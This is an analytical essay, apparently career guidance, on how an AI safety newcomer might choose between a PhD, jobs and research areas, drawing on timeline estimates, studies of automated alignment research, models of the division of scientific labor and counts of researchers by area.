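| 6 | 0.3 | 8 | 2.4 | 12 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 12 | 1.2 |

Each impact figure is ability multiplied by leverage. The newcomer can help most in three years, while the established researcher can help most now, because she has little left to learn. This supports Todd's advice that younger people should usually think more about the medium term.

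The newcomer's best year is when the product of her ability and leverage is highest. In the first three years her ability quadruples while leverage falls by a factor of only 1.4, so her impact rises. In the next three her ability doubles but leverage falls by a factor of 2.3, so her impact falls. Todd said that the best year is where the two curves cross, but this isn't quite right, because where they cross depends on the units. In the table, her ability and leverage are both 1 today, so the curves meet immediately. If we measured her ability as a share of its maximum, they would meet after about four years.

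She shouldn't wait three years before doing anything, since people gain much of their research ability by doing research. The figures are a reason to choose a first job partly for what it would teach her, even if another job would let her contribute slightly more this year.

It is also uncertain whether leverage will fall. In his earlier guide, Todd expected people to have far more leverage later, because each person would be able to direct hundreds of AI workers. If AI tools double everyone's output every three years, the newcomer's impact becomes 1, 5.6, 9.6 and 8, so her best year moves from year 3 to year 6. The established researcher's moves from now to year 3. Whether the newcomer should hurry therefore depends on whether safety work becomes crowded faster than AI makes her more productive.

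Ord agrees that work on AI safety has extra value now because the area is still neglected, but he thinks people who already care about AI risk may be giving too little weight to longer horizons. He once decided against writing another book because AGI seemed too close. But a book takes about five years to have much effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the risk of being too late removes only about a fifth of the book's expected value. If someone's best option before considering timelines would take 5–10 years to have much effect, Ord guesses that about half the time it will still be their best option after considering them.

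He adds that by 2035 other companies could be in the lead and AI could be built differently. This gives the graduate a reason to be wary of spending years on skills that are useful only with today's models.

### Starting a PhD

Ord lists a PhD among the projects that take years to bring benefits, and for many newcomers, whether to do one is the largest decision that timelines affect. A PhD in AI safety can take five years or more. It trains people to do research, but it also delays some of their work until it may matter less.

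In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Todd gave a rule of thumb for training of any kind. He said that a year spent becoming 20% more productive makes up for the lost work after four or five years, so even someone with a five-year horizon should do it. This is slightly too generous if she produces nothing during the year. Her four remaining years at 1.2 times her old output would equal 4.8 years of work, compared with 5 if she had skipped the training. She needs a horizon of six years to break even, or about 4.3 years if the training makes her 30% more productive, the figure in his guide. But most people do some useful work while they train, and PhD students are expected to publish, so they would break even sooner.

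Suppose the graduate would produce 1 unit a year in the interpretability job. During a five-year PhD, courses and teaching would reduce her output to 0.8 units a year, but afterwards she would produce 1.5. If she left the PhD after two years for a good research job, she would produce 1.3 units a year from then on.

| Horizon | Takes the job now | Leaves the PhD after two years | Finishes the PhD |
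|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| 8 years | 8 | 9.4 | 8.5 |
| 30 years | 30 | 38 | 41.5 |

With these figures, finishing the PhD is better than taking the job if her horizon is longer than 7 years, but better than leaving early only if it is longer than 12½ years. Leaving early is a good compromise because it is never the worst option in the table, and it is almost as good as the best one if the horizon turns out to be three years.

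She can also apply first and decide after two years whether to leave or finish, when she will know more about how fast AI is progressing and about the jobs open to her. If all three horizons are equally likely and she could tell by then which was right, she would average 17.9 units, compared with 17.5 if she always finished and 16.8 if she always left. The true benefit of waiting would be smaller, because two years of news won't settle which horizon is right. If she thinks a year of work in the shortest case is worth more than about five times as much as a year in the others, leaving is the better plan.

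Nanda has no PhD and jokes that not wasting five years on one was the most important reason for his success. In his more balanced advice to 80,000 Hours' listeners, he called it a common mistake to assume that a student has to finish a PhD. He sees a PhD as a place to learn, which has served its purpose once a student gets a research job where she expects to do better. Students can often take a year's leave of absence instead of dropping out, so they can return if the job disappoints them. Nanda persuaded Josh Engels, who was doing a PhD in interpretability, to leave a few years early and join his team at Google DeepMind. He admits that he is hardly neutral about that decision.

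Engels had already done excellent research when he left. A student with less to show might not get such an offer, and she would then have to choose between finishing and leaving without a good job. The column for leaving early therefore describes a successful student. A student who expects only a one in three chance of a good offer should compare the job mainly with finishing the PhD.

The strongest reason to finish a PhD may be to learn how to set new research agendas, which the table omits. Nanda thinks the field still needs people who can do this, and that PhDs are often better than industry jobs for learning it, because students usually have more freedom. Students can also use that freedom to explore, while employees may have to work on their team's agenda. But students often get less support, and Nanda knows many who were miserable. He says famous supervisors are often the worst because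 they have so little time, and he advises applicants to speak candidly to a supervisor's current students.

If the graduate starts her PhD in autumn 2027 and takes five years, she will finish in late 2032. On Kokotajlo's figures, as Ord reports them, there is a 63% chance that AI will match top experts at nearly all intellectual work by January 2033. Ord's own estimate is much lower, at one in five within five years, though it is for a different milestone. For someone who agrees with Kokotajlo, a PhD makes sense only if the first two or three years would be valuable by themselves, for instance because she would have a good supervisor and could publish useful safety research early. For someone who agrees with Ord, an ordinary five-year PhD can still make sense.

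A student who can't currently get a suitable research job has less to lose by starting a PhD. Her alternative might be an unrelated job or a year of studying alone, and a funded place with a good supervisor would be better than either.

### Whether specialist skill keeps its value

All these calculations assume that what the graduate learns will still be useful in a few years. AI systems already do some safety research, so she might spend years becoming good at work that they can do better and more cheaply.

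Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set AI agents to work on ten known problems in small open models, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, trained the model for about half an hour at a time and used the scores to decide what to try next. For comparison, 28 safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in the field, each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On all seven problems for which people submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass it.

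The comparison gives the agents an advantage, because they could test and revise their methods while the researchers couldn't, and their result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. But a second experiment is harder to dismiss. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the human ideas made no difference. An agent also costs about $4 an hour to run, not counting the hardware for training, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of a researcher's time.

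In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn gave 24 experts and 20 AI models the same kind of task, such as making a model resist adversarial prompts, and the experts had the chance to revise. The person or model only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI system wrote all the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. It cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. So AI's advantage on such tasks is no longer limited to writing code quickly.

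In both studies, however, someone else had already chosen the problem and decided how to measure success. AI systems seem much weaker when they have to judge which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two safety research proposals, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had strong preferences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about 10 percentage points, and nearly all the models scored close to chance.

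*TASTE* measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which projects would succeed. Before discussing the proposals, these experts agreed with each other only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues raised this to 77% by adding a discussion, keeping only confident judgements and leaving out close calls. One reader of *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, when the two proposals addressed different questions, which is closer to choosing between research areas.

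*IdeaTaste* (2026) found a similar weakness in other fields. It compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with what researchers in four fields later published. The models chose the same tasks and methods as people but rarely the same concrete approaches. Expert reviewers, who didn't know which proposals came from AI, thought the AI proposals fell furthest behind the human papers in their chances of success.

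If AI is better at solving well-defined problems than at choosing them, some of the graduate's options are more exposed to automation than others. Finding training methods for known failures is close to what the agents in the August study already do. Evaluations may be less exposed, because someone has to notice a failure and build a good test for it before agents can improve a score. It is unclear how exposed alignment theory is. AI gets quick feedback when it tries to prove a theorem, because a computer can check the proof, but not on whether the theorem is about the right thing.

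Specific advantages may therefore disappear well before her horizon ends. Suppose she tries evaluations for a year and finds she is three times as productive there, but only because she programs unusually well. Once AI does all the programming, she will produce no more in evaluations than in interpretability. The 3.5-year threshold for the trial now applies to how long her advantage lasts. Even with 30 years ahead of her, a year-long trial isn't worthwhile if the advantage she hopes to find will be gone in three years.

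AI also makes it easier to change area, because it helps newcomers, such as those Nanda supervises, learn faster. If it cuts the time a researcher loses in a move from six months to two, the horizon she needs to justify moving for a threefold improvement falls from nine months to three. This is a good reason to explore more, or at least to worry less about choosing the wrong area first.

The main reason to specialise is that judgement takes a long time to learn. A programmer can tell within minutes or hours whether her code works, but Nanda says researchers often need months to find out whether a project was a good idea. Someone who changes area every three months may never see how her choices turned out. A researcher might therefore do several short trials, with AI doing most of the coding, and then stay in one area long enough to learn which questions are worth asking.

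Even judgement may not remain a human strength for long. The efficiency of the best models in *TasteVal* has doubled about every three months since December 2025, although their final scores have improved much more slowly. Irving is most uncertain about whether AI will stay much better at tasks with checkable answers than at those that require intuition and long-term planning. The graduate can look for evidence in her own trials. Before each experiment, she could write down what she would try next, ask a model for its suggestion, and record whose ideas work better.

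## Models of how individual choices add up

Even if every newcomer to AI safety judged her own fit, switching costs and horizon correctly, the field could still end up with too many people in one area and too few in another. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, illustrates the problem with chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. Each has a better chance with X-ray crystallography than with guesswork and model-building, so they all choose crystallography. But only model-building could have revealed the structure, and they never find it.

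### Ten researchers and two areas

An example shows how much a field can lose this way. Ten researchers can each work in area A or area B. With *n* people, A succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − 0.5ⁿ) and B with probability 0.3(1 − 0.5ⁿ). Each extra person halves the gap between an area's chance of success and its upper limit, which is 60% for A and 30% for B. The two areas succeed or fail independently, and the field needs only one success.

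The last two columns assume that people in a successful area divide one unit of credit equally, and give the credit each can expect.

| People in A | People in B | Chance of at least one success | Credit per person in A | Credit per person in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.599 | 0.060 | – |
| 9 | 1 | 0.659 | 0.067 | 0.150 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.688 | 0.075 | 0.113 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.702 | 0.085 | 0.088 |
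| 6 | 4 | 0.706 | 0.098 | 0.070 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.703 | 0.116 | 0.058 |

If all ten researchers join the likelier area, A, the field has a 60% chance of success. The best split, with six in A and four in B, raises this to 71%. If nine are already in A, the tenth would add about 6 percentage points to the chance of success by joining B, but only 0.06 percentage points by joining A.

Kitcher also argues, more surprisingly, that selfish researchers may do better than high-minded ones. He imagines a neighbouring country where the chemists only want to win a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of getting it. They start to avoid the crowded method because each person using it has a smaller chance of winning. In the example, someone in A gains by moving to B until there are seven people in A and three in B. Moving would then lower a person's chance of winning from 0.085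 to 0.070, so nobody else moves. With this split, the field's chance of success is 70%, almost as high as with the best split.

Kitcher simplified the algebra by assuming that the two methods could not both succeed. His formulas then give 5.5 as the best number of researchers in A and about 6.7 as the number that selfish researchers settle on, so the result hardly changes.

Researchers who choose selfishly serve the field much worse when one option is a long shot. If B's chance of success had a ceiling of 5%, a lone researcher there would expect 0.025 units of credit, less than she would get in A alongside nine other people. But sending her to B would still raise the field's chance of success by about a percentage point. In this example, the field benefits from having someone in B if B's ceiling is above roughly 0.3%, while someone seeking credit goes there only if it is above 12%.

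All these results depend on how quickly each extra person's contribution shrinks as an area gains people. If each extra person closed only 5% of the remaining gap instead of half, the tenth person would still add more in A than the first would in B, and the field would do best with all ten in A. The case for spreading out is therefore weaker if most areas of AI safety are so short of people that each new researcher adds nearly as much as the one before, and stronger if newcomers to a popular area mostly repeat others' work.

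Many people enter AI safety to reduce a risk rather than to win a prize, so they could work wherever they would contribute most. Kitcher treats this as a more altruistic standard than choosing the method most likely to work. Following it requires knowing what everyone else is working on as well as which area is most promising.

### Areas that need several people

The first person in a new area may achieve little alone, because she may have nobody to check her work, no shared tools and no reviewers who understand it. Kitcher allowed for this with a second formula, in which an area's chance of success rises slowly at first, then faster once enough researchers have joined, and finally levels off.

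For instance, suppose twenty researchers face the same two ceilings, 60% for A and 30% for B, and each area needs six people to reach its ceiling. With *n* people, up to six, an area's chance of success is its ceiling multiplied by 3(*n*/6)² − 2(*n*/6)³. If all twenty are in A, each can expect 0.03 units of credit. Anyone who leaves alone for B can expect only 0.022, so nobody leaves. But if two leave together, each can expect 0.039, and others then gain by following. With 14 people in A and six in B, nobody gains by moving, and the chance of at least one success is 72% instead of 60%.

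Kitcher suggested that laboratory heads could solve this problem by taking their students with them. A newcomer to AI safety has no students to bring, but she can look for one other person who wants to try the same neglected area. Nanda's team changed direction together, so none of its members had to go first alone.

### Credit for being first

Scientists usually credit a discovery to whoever made it first, even if others were close behind. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens argues that this custom spreads researchers efficiently across projects, especially when a second success brings society little extra benefit.

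The example of the ten researchers illustrates his argument if we assume that the two areas are different routes to the same discovery and that each person's credit depends on how much she adds to her area's chance of success. With five people in A and four in B, the last researcher would add 0.94 percentage points to the chance of success of whichever area she joined. If only the first area to succeed gets credit, she should prefer A, because a success in B is more likely to come second. Her choice gives the best split, with six people in A and four in B.

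But if people in the winning area share the credit equally, the same rule can lead too many researchers to choose A. When both areas would succeed and each is equally likely to be first, the researchers settle at 8 to 2, and the field's chance of success falls to 69%. So whether credit for being first helps depends on how the winning group divides it.

The custom also has a drawback that neither model includes. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, argues that it discourages people from repeating earlier work, because a second result brings little or no reward. This matters less if first results are usually right, but he questions that assumption using evidence on how often findings can be repeated. In AI safety, a second group that tests whether a model deceives its users may do a lot of good by finding that the first group was mistaken. Two safeguards that work in different ways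 may also be worth far more than one.

### How sharing results can end exploration too soon

In Kitcher's model, researchers know each area's chances of success from the start. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon have criticised Kitcher's and Strevens's models. In *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg describes an alternative in which research approaches are points on a landscape, and scientists learn its shape only by exploring it. The philosopher Kevin Zollman also studied researchers who must learn as they go, and asked how much they should tell each other.

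His example is peptic ulcers. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined stomach tissue from more than 1,000 patients and concluded that bacteria could not live there. He had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly, but the study was large and widely read, and most researchers stopped looking for bacteria. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, who later showed that bacteria cause most ulcers, won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

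*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes Zollman's simulations in detail and tests them more widely. In the simplest version, from 2007, each simulated researcher chooses between two treatments. The researchers know that treatment A works 50% of the time. Treatment B works 50.1% of the time, but they know only that its rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. Each researcher starts with a random degree of confidence in B, and in each round she tries the treatment she thinks is better 1,000 times. She then updates her confidence using her own results and those of the researchers she is connected to. If everyone comes to prefer A, nobody collects more evidence about B, so the mistake becomes permanent.

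Zollman compared groups in which everyone saw all the results with groups arranged in a ring, where each researcher saw only her own results and her two neighbours'. The fully connected groups agreed sooner but were more often wrong. He found the same pattern in 2010 with a more flexible model. In that model, the researchers considered every possible success rate, and the simulation ran for 10,000 rounds.

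To see why, suppose five researchers try B 1,000 times each and, by bad luck, get 2,440 successes instead of the expected 2,505 or so. A researcher who began 60% confident in B and sees all 5,000 results drops to 48% and gives up on it, as does everyone else who started below about 62%. If she had seen only her own 1,000 results, with 488 successes, she would still be 58% confident and would keep testing B. Her later results could then persuade the others to return to it.

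Zollman found in 2010 that very firm initial beliefs could also keep researchers from abandoning B too early, even if they share everything. But if they are both stubborn and poorly informed, they may never agree, so the group benefits from disagreement only if it eventually ends.

Rosenstock and colleagues ran at least 10,000 simulations for each setting and found that the advantage of sharing less is fragile. In groups of ten, it shrank to less than two percentage points when B worked 51% of the time and vanished by 52.5%. It also shrank in larger groups and when each researcher collected more data per round. With 100 researchers and the original difference between treatments, fully connected groups found the better treatment 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average, while groups connected in a ring always found it but took 1,977 rounds.

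It is hard to tell which of these settings AI safety resembles. Its researchers may need years to learn whether an approach works, and a few striking results can mislead them, as in Zollman's original simulations. But the field has far more than ten people, and if some areas are many times more valuable than others, the difference should be easier to detect. Anyone who expects a short horizon has good reason to prefer the faster groups, since the slower groups' extra accuracy is useless if it comes too late.

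Some experiments with people support Zollman. Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, ran 16 competitions in which data scientists looked for solutions to complex statistical problems. Groups whose networks passed information less efficiently consistently found better solutions. Participants adopted another person's solution only if it was better than their own, so they risked copying a good solution before anyone had looked for a better one.

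Even so, a newcomer shouldn't stop reading other people's results. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that a field can avoid settling too early if some people keep testing unpopular options, or if everyone demands more evidence before giving up on one. Either way, researchers can still use all the available data. For example, a disappointing paper about control should lower her opinion of control a little, but less if everyone she knows has changed their mind because of the same paper.

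### Learning from other people's trials

When people can learn from each other's trials, each has less reason to do one herself. Consider ten newcomers with 15 years ahead of them, each producing one unit of research a year. A one-year trial of an unfamiliar area has a 5% chance of revealing that all ten could double their output there. Whoever does the trial loses a year's output and gains 14 × 0.05 = 0.7 units on average, so it isn't worthwhile for her. The other nine would also gain 0.7 units each on average from reading about it, so the group would have a net gain of 6 units, but nobody does the trial if everyone considers only her own output.

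Better odds only partly solve the problem. If a trial had a 20% chance of success, a person would gain 1.8 units on average by doing it herself but 2.8 if somebody else did it, so all ten might wait for a volunteer.

*Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature* (Kummerfeld and Zollman, 2016) uses simulations to question the common belief that science works best when institutions leave scientists alone. Groups of eight simulated researchers chose between a safe option, which always yielded 0, and a risky one, which yielded 1 on average with a standard deviation of 9. A single try of the risky option therefore looks worse than the safe one about 46% of the time. Each researcher usually chose the option with the better record so far, and tried the other with a fixed probability.

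Researchers who rarely explored did better in a ring network, where they saw fewer results, while those who explored often did better when they shared all their results, because nobody gave up on the risky option for good. Rosenstock and colleagues compared exploration rates of 5% and 35%, and when they varied the payoffs, both effects shrank as the risky option became more obviously superior.

Kummerfeld and Zollman concluded that scientists left to themselves can be inefficient, and that actively encouraging unpopular, risky science would help in some situations. A newcomer who cares about the whole field can act on this without waiting for an institution. She can count what others would learn from her trial as part of its value, and publish a short account, even if the trial fails, so that they can learn from it.

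She can't leave all her exploring to others, though, because their reports reveal much less about her own fit than about an area's value.

### Safe projects in biomedicine

Real scientists also seem to take fewer risks than would be best for everyone. Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015), in *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, analysed millions of biomedical articles published over 30 years. They built a network of molecules, linking two if they appeared in the same article. Scientists mostly worked close to important, well-studied molecules and became more conservative as their fields matured.

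UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) describes how Rzhetsky and colleagues tested thousands of other strategies on a supercomputer and compared how many experiments each needed to uncover the network. Under the efficient strategies, scientists took more risk over time, looking for more distant connections as they used up the nearby ones. The researchers think the usual strategies probably serve scientists' careers but slow discovery, especially in mature fields.

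Their measure counts how fast scientists find links between molecules, but some links matter far more than others. Cautious strategies also work fairly well in new fields, where nearby experiments have a good chance of finding something. Most areas of AI safety are young compared with biomedicine, so the problem may be less serious there. An older agenda with many researchers and fewer new results would be more like biomedicine.

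In a companion study, some of the same researchers found that scientists were six times as likely to repeat a known link as to report a new one. Papers with new links got more citations on average, but their citation counts varied more, and the researchers thought the extra citations didn't make up for the risk. The higher average is consistent with the pivot penalty, because a paper can be new to its field without being far from its author's earlier work.

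*Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (2024) suggests that this caution arises because outsiders can't easily see how hard a scientist worked or how risky the project was, so they can't reliably distinguish bad luck from laziness. When scientists reward colleagues for visible results, they encourage them to work hard, but also to choose projects that will produce something. Fellows at MATS who need a reference after twelve weeks face the same problem. They could reduce it by agreeing with a mentor beforehand what a well-run failure would look like, so that the mentor can report something favourable if the idea doesn't work.

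### Comparative advantage

To address these problems, 80,000 Hours says people with a common aim should think of their work as a shared portfolio. Each person considers how the community's members should be spread across areas, which areas have too few of them, and which gap she could fill while giving up the least compared with other people (her comparative advantage).

Crowding can give a person a comparative advantage in work that isn't her best. Suppose the graduate would produce 6 units a year in interpretability or 5 in evaluations, while her friend would produce 5 or 2. If both choose the same area, whoever arrives second finds the easier problems gone and produces half as much.

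| Graduate | Friend | Highest total output |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Interpretability | 6 + 2.5 = 8.5 |
| Interpretability | Evaluations | 6 + 2 = 8 |
| Evaluations | Interpretability | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| Evaluations | Evaluations | 5 + 1 = 6 |

The graduate and her friend are both best at interpretability, and the graduate is better at it than her friend. She should still be the one to do evaluations, because moving would reduce her output by only 1 unit, while it would reduce her friend's by 3. If she stays in interpretability because it is what she does best, and her friend moves to evaluations instead, they do worse than if both had stayed.

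The advice depends on crowding making the second person in interpretability less productive than the first. If both were equally productive, the pair would produce 11 units there, and neither should move. The advice also depends on the two agreeing on who moves. If both conclude that evaluations needs people and go there, they produce the lowest total in the table.

In a field of hundreds, nobody knows everyone else's strengths, but the jobs employers struggle to fill, such as managing research, are a useful guide to which skills are scarce. A researcher who would be only slightly less productive in a job that others can't do should take such shortages seriously. She also has to consider how long they will last, because the vacancy may be filled before she finishes retraining.

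### When differences in fit spread people out

People may spread out across research areas without anyone planning it, because they are good at different things. *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor*, a review of models including Kitcher's, Strevens's and Zollman's, concludes that many of the benefits of dividing scientific work come from using differences between people. Hill and colleagues similarly argue that science needs a diverse workforce because people lose so much when they change area.

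How widely people spread across areas depends on whether their personal fit varies more than the areas' apparent value. In the next table, everyone believes that a unit of work in area A is worth either two or ten times as much as a unit in B. People are equally productive in both areas on average, but some are relatively better at one, and each person chooses the area where their own work would be worth most. The first column gives the ratio of output in B to output in A for someone one standard deviation above the average, assuming the logarithm of that ratio follows a bell curve.

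| Relative output in B, one standard deviation above average | Share choosing B if A seems twice as valuable | Share choosing B if A seems ten times as valuable |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 4% | Almost none |
| 2 times | 16% | 0.05% |
| 3 times | 26% | 2% |
| 5 times | 33% | 8% |

If fit varies a lot and people think the areas are of similar value, a reasonable number will choose B without coordination. If they think A is ten times as valuable, hardly anyone will, even if B badly needs a few people. The share choosing B depends on the talents newcomers happen to have, so it may not match the share the field needs. A field that recruits mostly programmers, for example, will have few people who are better at theory.

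People also have to know their own fit before it can affect their choice. If all newcomers assume they would be equally good at both areas, they will all choose A. Exploring helps some people discover that they are unusually good at B and leave the crowd in A, a benefit that the model of one trial omits. The graduate's year of trials might help the field in this way even if most newcomers who spend such a year return to their first choice.

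### When shared advice brings them together

Advice can undo this spread if many people get it at once. When all ten researchers are in A, an adviser could truthfully tell any one of them that moving to B would do more good, because it would raise the field's chance of success from 60% to 66%. But each of them has good reason to move only if most of the others stay, and if all ten follow the advice, the chance falls to 30%.

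They could avoid this without a meeting if each used a random number to decide, with a 40% chance of moving to B. The field's chance of success would then average about 69.5%, compared with 70.6% for the best split. In practice, advisers would do better to say how many people an area needs and to update the figure when enough have joined. Someone who reads that "evaluations needs about 50 more people" can check whether that many have already joined, which she couldn't do if she read only that "evaluations is neglected".

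Delays make bunching worse. A newcomer may read a two-year-old guide, spend another year training and then arrive with everyone else who read it. A recommendation that was correct when written could therefore send people to an area after its shortage of researchers has ended. Advice to choose by fit is less likely to cause bunching, because it can lead different readers to different areas. Readers will still bunch if they all judge their fit with the same coding test or can find mentors in only one area.

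Popular advice also makes one opinion look like many, as in Nanda's example of Alice and Bob. A newcomer should therefore ask people what they have seen for themselves before treating their opinions as independent.

*The Mix Matters* simulates researchers facing a bandit problem. When those who disagreed moved towards each other's views, this harmed their research only if they mostly pursued whichever hypothesis currently looked best. A newcomer can therefore take an adviser's view of the most valuable area seriously and still spend a few weeks testing another one. If she publishes what she finds, the next person to ask the adviser may get better advice.

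## What AI safety researchers work on

An adviser needs to know how many people work on evaluations before saying how many more are needed. Nobody keeps a register of AI safety researchers, but there are rough estimates based on conference papers, staff lists, and a yearly review of the field's output. These estimates disagree so much that an area can look crowded in one and almost empty in another.

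### Papers, staff and agendas

The largest count of AI safety papers covers ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conferences. A language model read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019, picked out those about AI safety and assigned each to one of 17 topics. It found 9 safety papers in 2019 and 999 in 2026, although the 2026 figure leaves out NeurIPS. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% to 8.3%.

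| Topic | Papers, 2019–2026 | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to fool a model) | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising models on tasks people can't easily check) | 164 | 7% |
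| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 2% |
| Monitoring | 53 | 2% |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 2% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1% |
| Agent foundations (the mathematics of agency and goals) | 27 | 1% |
| Control | 9 | 0.4% |
| Five other topics | 44 | 2% |

Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. There were hardly any papers on dangerous capabilities, scheming or monitoring in the early years.

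A second estimate, from 2025, put the field at about 600 full-time technical researchers, with another 500 people in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. Its compiler listed 70 technical organisations and estimated from their websites how many people at each worked on safety. Adding up these figures for the organisations still active gives about 210 people in miscellaneous research, 122 in interpretability, 100 in evaluations and 82 in the safety of language models. No other category has more than 30.

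This split is crude because each organisation has only one label. All 40 people listed at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers, although the company also has teams for control and alignment evaluations. Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind falls under miscellaneous research. The list includes one organisation twice, but the total is probably still much too low. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI pointed out that the list counted 10 people in his group when it had about 18, and that it left out Chinese groups and the many academics who work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation. The compiler agreed that the figure measures only staff at safety organisations.

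The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* took a third approach, sorting a year of papers and blog posts into about 70 agendas and estimating how many full-time people worked on many of them. It estimated that more than 500 worked on "iterative alignment", which mostly means training models to behave as their developers want. That is almost as many people as the second estimate found in the whole technical field. The review includes staff at AI companies who do this training as part of making a product, and whether they are safety researchers depends on the definition.

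At the other end, the review listed at least 16 agendas with ten people or fewer. Half of these were theoretical, including work on how an AI could modify itself without changing its goals, and on natural abstractions, which Ngo thought newcomers overrated. The learning-theoretic agenda, which includes the infra-Bayesianism that Larsen had planned to study, had three people. Three more projects were active but had published nothing that year. The review listed only two lines of work as inactive: about half of the research at Meta's long-standing AI lab FAIR, and an effort to build a science of evaluations, which according to the review might be continuing elsewhere.

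The *Shallow review* spent only about two hours on each agenda and acknowledges in its *Methodology* that it mostly captured work on problems people can already write papers about. An area where researchers think for years before publishing would look emptier than it is.

The next table compares the three counts.

| Area | Conference papers, 2019–2026 | Staff at organisations with this label, 2025 | Full-time people in the *Shallow review* |
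|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 122 | 100–200 on reverse engineering alone |
| Evaluations | 55 on dangerous capabilities | 100 | 20–50 on miscellaneous evaluations alone |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 11 | 10 on theory, 10–15 on tools |
| Control | 9 | 11 | 5–50 |

Few conference papers are about evaluations, but much of this work happens at companies, government institutes and nonprofits such as METR, which often publish reports instead. Conference papers also underrepresent work on control. The review listed 22 pieces of work on it from a single year, more than twice as many as the conference study found in eight years. Some of the difference may come from the language model, which had to choose one topic for papers that could fit several.

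### How large a crowd should be

The field does best when one more researcher would add about as much in any area as in any other. A valuable area may need a very large number of researchers to reach that point, so even a perfect count wouldn't show whether an area has too many.

Suppose *n* people in an area produce *v*√*n* units of value, where *v* is higher for more important areas. Each extra person then adds about *v*/(2√*n*). Making this equal across two areas gives

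*n*₁/*n*₂ = (*v*₁/*v*₂)².

The staff estimate has 122 people in interpretability and 8 in agent foundations, a ratio of about 15 to 1. With this formula, that split is ideal if *v* is about four times as high for interpretability as for agent foundations. But if value grows more slowly, as *v* ln *n*, each extra person adds about *v*/*n*, and the split is ideal only if *v* is about 15 times as high. Someone who thinks *v* is eight times as high should therefore conclude that interpretability has too few people under the first formula but too many under the logarithmic one.

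So two people can agree on every number in the tables and still disagree about where the graduate should go, because they may differ on how valuable each area is and how quickly its researchers run out of useful things to do. The second question is easier to investigate, for instance by asking people in an area which good projects nobody has time for.

### The charge that researchers pick easy problems

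Some researchers think the field's effort is badly misallocated across problems. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth, who works on alignment theory, compares most of his colleagues to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. He argues that they work on problems where they can make progress and neglect the ones most likely to decide whether humanity survives.

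Wentworth illustrates this with two newcomers. One spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of extracting what a model has learned even when its answers are false. She learns why the problem is hard, sees that she is making no progress and moves to governance. The other works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge which is right. He gets some small results, feels he is making progress and keeps his funding.

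The first newcomer followed the career advice when she tried an area, learned that she couldn't contribute and left. But this causes a problem if everyone does it. Suppose 100 people start on a hard problem and 100 on an easy one, and each year those who get no results leave. If a fifth of the people on the hard problem get results each year, and four-fifths of those on the easy one, then after two years 4 people remain on the hard problem and 64 on the easy one, regardless of how important each problem is.

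Wentworth also thinks many people never properly try the hard problem. They glimpse its core, don't know where to begin, switch to something easier and justify the switch afterwards. This is much harder to check than his first argument. He expects people to have a justification whether or not they avoided the hard problem, so even a good one is little evidence either way. He thinks AI companies make this worse by preferring theories of safety that allow them to keep racing.

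His remedy is to recruit people with roughly the technical ability of a postdoctoral physicist. He thinks people need that much ability to find a way to make progress on the hardest problems, whereas student effective altruism groups mostly attract ordinary science and engineering undergraduates. He would also like the recruits to form a community largely separate from the existing field, so that their peers reward progress on those problems.

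The best reply is that people are often right to prefer problems they can make progress on. A researcher's poor fit for a problem can outweigh its importance, just as poor fit for an area can. A critical review posted under the essay argues that much of what Wentworth complains about is sensible prioritisation, and that he mostly dislikes other people's taste in research. Wentworth admits that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. This essay assumes they aren't, which he argues for in other essays.

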